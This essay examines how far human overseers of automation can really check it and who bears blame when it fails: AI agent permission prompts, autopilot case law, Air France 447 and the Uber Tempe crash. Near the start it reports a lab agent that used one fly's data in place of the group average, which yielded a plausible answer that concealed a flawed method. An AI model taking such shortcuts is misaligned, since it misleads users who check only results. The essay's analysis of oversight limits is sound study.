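An AI agent may edit files, run commands or log in to the user's accounts. Developers commonly make agents ask permission before some of these actions. A user who wanted to get rid of a chore then has to supervise the agent doing it, usually without any training.

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks before taking consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, quotes this as a typical promise of human oversight. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 explicitly required users to evaluate whether the output was accurate and suitable before using or sharing it, a duty that most people probably accept without reading it.

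Cigna's patients believed that somebody else was checking on their behalf, whereas a company that provides an AI agent assures users that they are doing the checking themselves. A user who is reassured by this but doesn't look at what the agent does has misunderstood that the protection depends on their own checking.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight of an agent requires users to know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and intervene in time. In the agents they observed, developers had concentrated on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, partly because adding a prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, users may not be able to tell when to press a pause button, which makes it of little use.

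In a computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, for example, researchers were testing how well agents performed ordinary scientific tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range.

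The answer was about right, and a user who checked only the answer would have approved it. But the method would have failed with a less typical fly. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher pointed out that every label could easily shift by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. The program would still run without errors, and the graph would look plausible. An approval prompt before each command would do little to catch such a mistake, because no single command would look dangerous.

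Checking all of an AI agent's steps can take more time than the task is worth. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that received a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read them, and looking up the answer by hand might well be quicker.

Users can also set limits before the agent starts, for example by restricting which folders it can open. These limits prevent some kinds of damage even if users pay little attention later. But users have to foresee what could go wrong, and writing detailed instructions uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

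Passi and Singh worry that users will become moral crumple zones for failures that developers and employers shaped. Their examples make this plausible, but most come from one laboratory where people were deliberately looking for mistakes, and the study does not measure how many errors ordinary users catch. The laboratory's researchers did find the shortcut with the flies, so experts with enough time and a record of the agent's steps can evidently provide real oversight. Few people approving a prompt during a working day are in that position.

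### How often users refuse

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. It was introducing a mode in which software makes some of these decisions instead, and gave "approval fatigue" as a reason, meaning that people stop paying attention to prompts when they see too many.

A 93% approval rate could result from rubber-stamping or from careful review of an agent that mostly proposes sensible actions. At that rate, users refuse 70 of every 1,000 prompts. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 are for harmful actions. The 70 refusals might include all 10 or none of them. If users refused at random, they would stop 7% of the harmful actions on average. For readers to know how much protection the prompts provide, Anthropic would have to report which actions users refused and which they should have refused.

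Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

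Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. In Baum and Laux's terms, users change from a gate to a switch. That may be sensible, since someone who watches the general direction of the work can notice a bad plan even when each command looks harmless. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks or have stronger opinions about how to write the code, and an interruption to rename a variable counts the same as one that prevents the loss of a database.

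Human approval of software's work sometimes stops serious harm, so it isn't only a formality. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026, a human code reviewer stopped a harmful change. One success can't establish how often reviewers fail.

Code review also has advantages over a permission prompt. The reviewer normally sees the complete proposed change, with the old and new lines side by side, and can ask for an explanation before the change becomes part of the product. The reviewer is usually someone other than the author, and reviewing is a recognised part of their job. A user who gets a prompt halfway through a task sees only one step and wants the task to continue.

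### Whether a quick approval is a careless one

| | Insurance doctors | Military approvers | Users of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they see** | At Cigna, mismatched codes but no patient file, according to former staff. At UnitedHealth, the patient's clinical information, according to the company. | Not public for Minab | A proposed action or result, sometimes with a long record of steps |
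| **Time per decision** | 1.2 seconds on average at Cigna, not disclosed at UnitedHealth | Not public for Minab | Depends on the user |
| **Authority to refuse** | Medical directors decide on denials. UnitedHealth's coordinators can approve care but not deny it. | A human has the final say, according to Amodei | Users can refuse an action or stop the agent |
| **How often they refuse** | Not disclosed | Not public | 7% of prompts in Claude Code |
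| **What outsiders hear** | Doctors or clinical staff decide | A human makes the final decision | The user is always in control |

Users of AI agents have the clearest authority to refuse, but are often the least prepared to use it. Insurance doctors have the relevant training, but those at Cigna apparently didn't have the patients' files. The public has only the assurance to go on when judging the approver in Minab.

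Cigna's 1.2 seconds is the only firm figure for review time. It is very strong evidence that doctors did not study patients' records, because nobody can do that in a second, but much weaker evidence that the denials were wrong. Comparing two codes is simple, and the medical judgement went into the list that Cigna's staff had drawn up beforehand. Likewise, a user may approve commands at a glance because the agent is working on a copy of the files and can't damage the originals, and an officer may need only a minute to approve a target that analysts have studied for weeks.

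Such earlier checks work well for cases their designers foresaw, but less well for a patient who needs a test to establish the diagnosis that would justify it, or for a building whose use has changed since the last analysis. A final approver is useful mainly in these unusual cases, and can recognise one only with information about the particular patient or building. Without that information, the approver can do little more than repeat the earlier check, however long the review takes.

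Cigna could have told patients that software had compared their codes with a list and that no doctor had opened their file. They would then have known that an appeal was their first chance to have someone read it, and more than 5% might have appealed.

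## Pilots, autopilots and the law of operator responsibility

If one of Cigna's patients sued the doctor who signed a denial, the court would have to decide what the doctor's job was before it could decide whether the doctor had done it badly. Judges have faced the same problem with pilots since the 1940s. An autopilot can fly a plane for most of a journey, and after a crash the court may have to decide what the pilot still had to do while it was on.

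### What a claimant has to prove

Most of these lawsuits are about negligence, which in American and British law has four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to take care, and breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been in the same position. The breach must also have caused damage, and the damage must be of a kind the law compensates, such as an injury. A driver who reads a text message at the wheel has been careless, but is not liable to a pedestrian if the car misses, or if the pedestrian stepped out so suddenly that an attentive driver would have hit them too.

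The duty comes first because whether conduct is careless depends on what the duty required. Leaving a file unread is a breach only if reasonable care required reading it. The benefits reviewer's contract is evidence of what care required, but it doesn't bind the court, which may decide that a careful person would have done more than the employer asked. Courts are also often reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss.

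Careless operators seldom pay damages themselves. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a court can find that a pilot flew negligently and order the airline to pay.

### A fighter plane under "robot control"

On the morning of 18 July 1947, a US Army "Black Widow" fighter was flying over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 miles per hour under automatic control. It collided with an Aeronca Cub, a small private plane, and killed the Cub's 23-year-old owner and his 18-year-old passenger. The army pilot said he didn't know he had hit another plane until he got back to base.

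The claims against the US government came before the federal district court in northern Ohio as *Brouse v. United States* (1949). The pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds and never seen the Cub. Judge Freed found that the army plane had been flown without a proper lookout and in breach of federal flying rules, and that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision. He wrote that for the people in charge of a plane under robot control, the obligation "to keep a proper and constant lookout is unavoidable", and he thought this particularly clear on an established airway. He ordered the government to pay a total of $19,882.50.

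In his short opinion, Freed did not say whether he disbelieved the pilot or thought looking every 15 seconds was not enough. A plane at that speed covers nearly a mile between looks, so he could have meant either.

*Brouse* is weak evidence that the law ignores automation, though arguments for that idea sometimes start with it. The fighter's automatic controls held its course but could not see other aircraft, so keeping a lookout was still the pilot's job. With his hands free, he had, if anything, more attention to spare for it. Expecting this of him was reasonable in Porter's sense, since the duty was feasible and imposed almost no burden.

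The same separation of tasks appears in a shipping case from three years earlier. In *The Medford* (1946), a federal court in New York found that a ship called the Barry collided while an automatic device known as the "iron mike" was steering. A quartermaster stood ready to take the wheel within seconds. But somebody still had to keep watch in the fog, and the Barry had no lookout at her bow, only one on a bridge about 110 feet further back.

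### Blaming the autopilot

In later cases, the autopilot itself was suspected. Pilots rarely blame it themselves, because many of them die in the crash, so the claim usually comes from injured passengers, bereaved families or insurers. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of accountability in automated flight, describes several of these cases.

In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a passenger was hurt when a faulty autopilot made the plane pitch suddenly. The crew did all that could be asked of an overseer by switching it off and flying on normally, but the passenger had already been injured. A jury cleared the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict and held that the airline had to prove the accident had an unknown and unpreventable cause. Mechanics had replaced part of the autopilot the day before the accident. According to *Development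 of Automation in Aviation and Public Perception*, a review by the Canadian law firm BLG, the appeal court saw possible errors in that work and in earlier maintenance. Elish and Hwang class this as strict liability, where a defendant is liable even without being careless. The rule they describe seems milder, because an airline could still win by proving that the cause was unpreventable.

Courts have also blamed pilots for leaving the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed while landing in the turbulent wake of a large jet, and the claimant blamed air traffic control. The court found that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence, and that the pilot had caused the crash by not using it and by misusing other instruments. In 1981 a court in Washington state reached a similar conclusion about a pilot who flew into cloud without his autopilot, went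 into a spiral and crashed. A pilot can therefore be found careless for relying on the autopilot too much or too little. These two rules are consistent, since in each case the court considered what a careful pilot would have done with the equipment on board. Together, though, they leave less room for honest misjudgement than either does alone. The mock jurors who punished radiologists for dismissing a correct AI flag were applying something like the rule in *Klein*.

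Claims against manufacturers have often failed over the extent of the manufacturer's duty. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the claimant argued that the crew of a plane that hit a mountain had accidentally switched off the autopilot because its maker, Bendix, had fitted a switch without a guard. The court rejected the claim, noting that Bendix's manual warned that the switch could be operated accidentally and reasoning that the design gave warning of such carelessness even though it did not prevent it. The ruling left the risk with the crew, although an engineer might call the switch a design fault.

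*Glorvigen v. Cirrus* (2012) was decided even more clearly on the question of duty. A small private plane crashed in poor weather, and the claimants said that its maker, Cirrus, should have trained the buyer to use the autopilot to escape such conditions. According to BLG, Cirrus accepted that it had a duty to warn of dangers but persuaded the Minnesota courts on appeal that this did not include training a pilot to fly proficiently. The quality of the training therefore could not make Cirrus liable.

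Sometimes the jury never hears the evidence about the machine. After a military transport plane crashed and killed all 21 people on board, families blamed an autopilot mode that limited the pilot's control without signaling that it was active. In *Ferguson v. Bombardier* (2007), the trial court had excluded their expert's evidence of defects. The remaining evidence pointed to a badly loaded plane in turbulence, whose balance shifted further when the pilot left his seat to go to the toilet.

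### Final authority

The federal regulation behind these cases, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. The rule does not distinguish between flying by hand and flying on autopilot, and its wording has stayed the same for decades.

Other rules are meant to give the pilot real control over the autopilot. American standards for small aircraft require that the pilot be able to switch it off quickly or overpower it. Under federal guidance, the plane must stay safe even if the pilot, after recognising a malfunction, takes three seconds to start correcting it when climbing, cruising or descending, or one second when manoeuvring or approaching to land. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

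Elish and Hwang argue that control of aircraft moved to machines while responsibility stayed with pilots. In 1947, the year of the collision over Wauseon, a military plane crossed the Atlantic flown by a program on punched cards while most of its crew, according to *Time* magazine, played cards and read books. Reporters called such devices foolproof. Courts nevertheless fitted autopilots into existing law with little disruption, without shifting more of the liability to their designers. Lawyers who specialise in the field told Elish and Hwang that claimants very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers, which leaves the operator as what they call a "liability sponge".

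Accident investigators did the same. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed soon after take-off in 1934, officials named the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank as the probable cause. They listed the faulty fuel gauge and the supervisors' failure to establish how much fuel the plane used only as contributing factors.

The claim needs qualifying, because Elish and Hwang write of the pilot "and by extension in most cases, airline", and the difference between the two matters a great deal to anyone worried about what happens to human operators. The government paid in *Brouse*, and American Airlines was the defendant in *Nelson*. In these cases the cost fell more on the organizations that run aircraft than on the companies that make autopilots, but the cases are not evidence that individual pilots paid for the machine's mistakes.

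Manufacturers have also succeeded partly because autopilot faults are hard to prove. A crash usually destroys the autopilot, and electronic parts leave fewer traces of a fault than mechanical ones. In *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft*, where there was good evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned as the pilot disengaged it, an appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's maker. Elish and Hwang themselves call the early cases mixed.

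### The moral crumple zone

Four years later, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, generalized this history into an argument. Designers give a machine most of the control but keep a person nearby to take over when it can't cope, which people do badly after long periods of watching. By rule and by habit, that person still counts as the one in charge. When something goes wrong, the operator is at the scene, while the engineers and managers who shaped the situation are elsewhere and did their work years earlier. The operator therefore absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology rather than the human.

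Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside, though she thinks those perceptions can influence liability. She describes the operator as having "limited control", which is a weaker claim than saying the operator could not have prevented the harm. Only the weaker claim fits her two main cases.

The first is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so water drained from the core. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the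 uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks of the accident. The presidential commission criticised systemic problems at the plant and called for better control room design, but it still wrote early in its report that without "human failures" this would have been a minor incident.

That sentence is true in a narrow sense. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the plant would probably have cooled itself, so they had enough control to defeat a working safety system. Elish writes that they lacked the information or authority to take corrective action. The lack of information is well supported, but they plainly had authority over the pumps. The control room hid the state of the reactor, which misled them. In the terms used for experiments on reviewers, they raised a false alarm and overturned a correct output, and a reasonable person reading the same instruments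 might have done the same.

### Air France 447

Elish's second case has since been through the French criminal courts. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Without valid readings, the autopilot disconnected and the computers stopped preventing dangerous manoeuvres. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down.

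The aircraft's design made this harder to see. When the nose was at its most extreme angle, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. One pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

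Elish writes that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to save the aircraft with a fairly simple recovery. But she notes that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers flying largely automated planes, and that the autopilot had behaved as its certification required. If a machine counts as working correctly whenever it hands over control in time, only the human can be found to have failed. The guidance she cites on handover times applies to small aircraft and so did not govern an A330, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact times.

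French crash investigators described the frozen tubes, weak training and confusing feedback as well as the crew's mistakes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019. A higher court revived it, and in April 2023 a trial court acquitted both companies. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial judges found the companies had been imprudent but saw no indisputable causal link with the crash. At trial, the criminal case failed on causation, as many negligence claims do.

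On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Its list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), mostly covers what the companies failed to give the pilots.

Airbus had not programmed the cockpit display to explain the source of the fault in the first seconds. It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had kept the sensor failure classified as "major", although a "dangerous" classification would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft, and it had been slow to inform airlines. Air France had not trained its crews for this situation and had given too little weight to their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

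Those earlier incidents can support either side. Crews had survived iced sensors and reported them, which suggests that a competent pilot could cope. But the reports gave Air France a warning that it did not properly pass on, and the next crew met the problem at night in a storm.

The court rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes it as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The list of faults is more restrained, describing each as contributing indirectly but certainly to the deaths. The pilots had died and were not on trial, so the court could convict the companies without finding that the pilots had flown well. Still, Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the president of the victims'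 association felt the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots, and the French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed it in its statement *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

The convictions may be overturned, as both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus (2026) objects that the ruling contradicts the judges' 2019 decision and earlier submissions by prosecutors.

The outcome partly supports Elish's argument and partly weakens it. The appeal court agreed with her that designers and managers had shaped the failure, but that finding moved responsibility away from the operators, which the crumple zone is supposed to prevent. She could reply that she expects crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, and that the correction here took 17 years.

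Elish also gives an example in which no moral crumple zone formed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that they had received no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could tell something was wrong only when patients felt pain. The comparison suggests that operators attract blame mainly when they had some visible chance to act. This is awkward for the theory, because in those cases they may deserve part of the blame.

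### Whether pilots should carry it

There is a good case for holding pilots responsible. They train for years, hold a licence that they can lose, earn a professional salary and can overrule the autopilot at any moment. They also accept the job knowing the rule. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since one cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. A captain who is responsible for the flight also has a strong reason to refuse a plane with a doubtful repair, which benefits passengers even if no case goes to court.

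Responsibility might also keep pilots alert, but this is harder to show. In the research Elish cites, pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and it fell while 14 CFR 91.3 was in force. Perhaps it would have fallen further without the rule. But pilots are on board and could die in a crash, and if that risk doesn't keep them alert, the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to.

Another objection is that manufacturers are sometimes held responsible. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within months of each other in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and the pilots could not regain control. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing had left the software out of the aircraft's manuals and that most pilots did not know about it.

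In November 2021, Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a court filing and agreed not to "ascribe fault to" the captain or first officer, according to FlightGlobal. It admitted producing a plane with an unsafe condition that was a proximate cause of the families' losses (Aviation Week, *Boeing accepts sole liability for fatal 737 Max crash in Ethiopia*). Later trials therefore decided only how much Boeing owed the families. One jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old passenger (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million*, 2026), and another awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee (News Central TV, *Chicago Jury Awards $29 Million for Boeing Crash*).

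This is a serious exception to the history that Elish and Hwang told in 2015. It is less of a problem for the crumple zone idea, because Elish allows that an egregious product defect can prevent people from blaming the operator. The legal question also remains open, because Boeing admitted liability and no jury had to decide how far a pilot's duty extends when a hidden system takes over. Judges do not have a general bias in favour of machines either. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes an experiment in which 933 American trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to one with a human driver.

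### From the cockpit to the reviewer's desk

Most of the reasons for holding pilots responsible do not apply to a typical reviewer of AI output. A pilot's duties are set out in published regulations and checklists, while a benefits reviewer's duties might be described in a contract only as "review decisions". Pilots need a licence and practise for rare emergencies that the autopilot can't handle. A reviewer may start after one training session and never see an example of the software's worst mistakes. A reviewer might also have 500 files to check in a week, whereas a pilot is responsible for one aircraft at a time.

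The captain and the reviewer differ most in authority. A captain can refuse to take off, while the reviewer can at best reverse a decision and cannot take the software out of service, ask for fewer files or choose which ones to see. An employer who copied only the first half of 14 CFR 91.3 into the reviewer's contract would make the reviewer responsible for the system without giving them final authority over it. Jones (2015) gives a similar warning in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, based on five case studies of American and European law. Lawmakers facing a problem with automation tended simply to insert a person or remove one, and the value they wanted to protect ended up less safe.

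After a plane crash, investigators can also use flight data and voice recordings to reconstruct what the crew saw and heard. That record helped the Paris court look beyond the pilots. If an agency keeps only the reviewer's name and the final decision, an investigator will find little beyond the reviewer's mistake.

The reviewer's job is easier in one respect, because a reviewer who is unsure can usually put a file aside and ask a colleague. The crew of Flight 447 had less than five minutes, in the dark, with alarms sounding. A reviewer who approves an obviously wrong decision with the documents open and time to read them has a weaker excuse than those pilots had.

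*Brouse* would support holding the reviewer to that much. The judge expected the army pilot to look out of the window because he could have seen the Cub through it. The benefits reviewer has no way to see 9,500 of the 10,000 weekly decisions, and only the agency can provide one.

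## Safety drivers and car owners in court

Unlike the benefits reviewer, a safety driver in a self-driving test car can see the situation directly through the windscreen, and can take control by touching the wheel or a pedal. If it is ever fair to blame an overseer, it should be fair here. The owner of a car with driver assistance has the same view and controls, but usually no training. American courts have dealt with a fatal crash involving each kind of driver.

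### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing Vasquez.

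| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that the object would stay still or continue along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Switched to "bicycle" and again predicted no collision | Down |
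| 1.5 | 44 mph | Switched to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Switched to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and held back the brakes for one second | Down, then up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Switched off as Vasquez took the wheel | At the road |

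Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the company knew about this hazard and was relying on its safety drivers to deal with it. It trained them for jaywalkers using motorised dummies on a closed course, and they routinely encountered real ones.

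Uber had programmed the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard or the driver was meant to take over, but the car gave the driver no signal that the delay had begun. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The alert in Tempe therefore came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

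A standard Volvo of the same model could warn its driver of pedestrians and brake for them automatically. Uber disabled both functions whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

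Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber solved the technical conflicts before it resumed testing nine months later, so it could have kept this protection.

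### What Uber asked of Vasquez

Vasquez's duties were much clearer than the benefits reviewer's. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the software, take control in an emergency, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber also banned phones. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

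On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Records from a streaming service show that her personal phone was playing a television programme throughout the drive.

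Her lawyers gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, which displayed a messaging program used by Uber employees. If so, she was partly distracted by work. But she had told the NTSB that she was attending to the tablet, and according to the tablet's data, she wasn't using it. No trial tested any of these accounts, and in all of them she was looking away from the road.

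The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Tempe's police chief at first told a newspaper that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) recounts that about three months later, the police calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg, and called the crash "entirely avoidable". The dashcam video that the public saw had made the road look much darker than it was.

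Vasquez therefore failed to perform a clear duty that she could have performed at that moment. In Porter's terms this is deficient performance, and more obviously so than anything the benefits reviewer did. It is harder to say whether Uber could reasonably depend on one person to perform that duty for hours at a time.

The safety driver had to notice a danger that the car's software had misclassified, with no signal that the software had made an error. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. A driver who followed this rule would have little time left to act. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, so most of what drivers saw gave them no reason to intervene.

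According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse as failures become rarer. Google learned this in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road. Wired reports that they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Google ended the experiment within weeks.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one at the wheel and one recording events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, saying that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough. The change allowed Uber to run more cars. Employees told Wired they had heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber says cost was not a factor. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed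 executives urging them to put the second person back.

Vasquez would have found it much harder to watch television, or even to read messages for long, with a colleague beside her, though a colleague busy with a laptop might not have seen Herzberg either. Removing the second person also gave the remaining driver a reason to look away from the road, because she now had to use the tablet herself. These conflicting duties did not cause the Tempe crash, since Vasquez had last touched the tablet 19 minutes earlier.

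Uber filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at the recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had no reprimands on her record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which don't measure whether a driver is watching the road.

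After the crash in March 2018, Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Both measures were possible before the crash. Without them, Uber's safety standard was deficient, which made Vasquez's poor performance more likely and harder to discover.

### The safety board and the prosecutors

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

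Visual Expert, a site about human factors in accidents, objects that the board's statement of probable cause "points the finger at Ms. Vasquez" and leaves out the contributing factors. The objection is partly fair, because journalists tend to repeat the probable cause and shorten the rest. But the board does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars using its report in lawsuits for damages over the crash. Its six recommendations went to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal vehicle regulator and an association of state motor vehicle officials, and none concerns what an individual driver should do.

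It calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is only partly convincing. The television show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not start it because she had become bored on that drive. She may have learned from her 70 or so earlier laps that the car could drive without her help, and perhaps also that nobody checked the camera.

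The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, decided whether to prosecute the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to the local office. In *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, Wamsley quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who warned that the letter did not exonerate Uber and might be of little help in predicting future cases.

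Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) leaves the offence undesignated, so the court could later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike homicide, it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore establishes that Vasquez created a serious risk, but not that a careful safety driver would have saved Herzberg. The safety board's analysis suggests that a careful driver probably would have.

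At the hearing, the prosecutor Tiffany Brady said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Vasquez had at least two jobs, because Uber had also given her the second operator's job. Watching the road was the more important of the two, but she was doing neither. Her lawyer, Albert Morrison, argued that with only one employee in the car, a crash was a matter of time. He told the judge that the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all shared responsibility, according to 12News.

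Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for a sum the daughter put in the low millions, and it later settled with her parents and son, Wired reports. As in many of the aviation cases, the employer compensated the family, but here only the operator got a criminal record. The Paris appeal court in the Flight 447 case convicted an airline for failings that resemble Uber's, such as poor training and neglected warnings, but no American court considered whether Uber's were criminal.

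Vasquez is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them. She could have seen Herzberg by looking up. Several of her former colleagues agreed. One, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo on duty, told Wired that watching a phone for seconds at a time was far worse. The case for calling the outcome unfair depends more on the lack of consequences for the people who decided that she should work alone and unchecked than on her own treatment.

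### The crash in Key Largo

Unlike Vasquez, who was an employee with a written procedure, George McGee was driving his own car, a 2019 Tesla Model S, and his duties as an overseer came from traffic law and Tesla's instructions. On 25 April 2019, he was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, according to Electrek, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

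Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of a 2025 opinion in the case, gives the speed as 65 mph and reports that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. The failure therefore differed from the one in Tempe, where the software never identified what was in front of the car. Detecting something and stopping for it are separate functions, and in 2019 Autopilot did not stop for stop signs. A driver who saw a stop sign appear on the car's display might easily not have known that.

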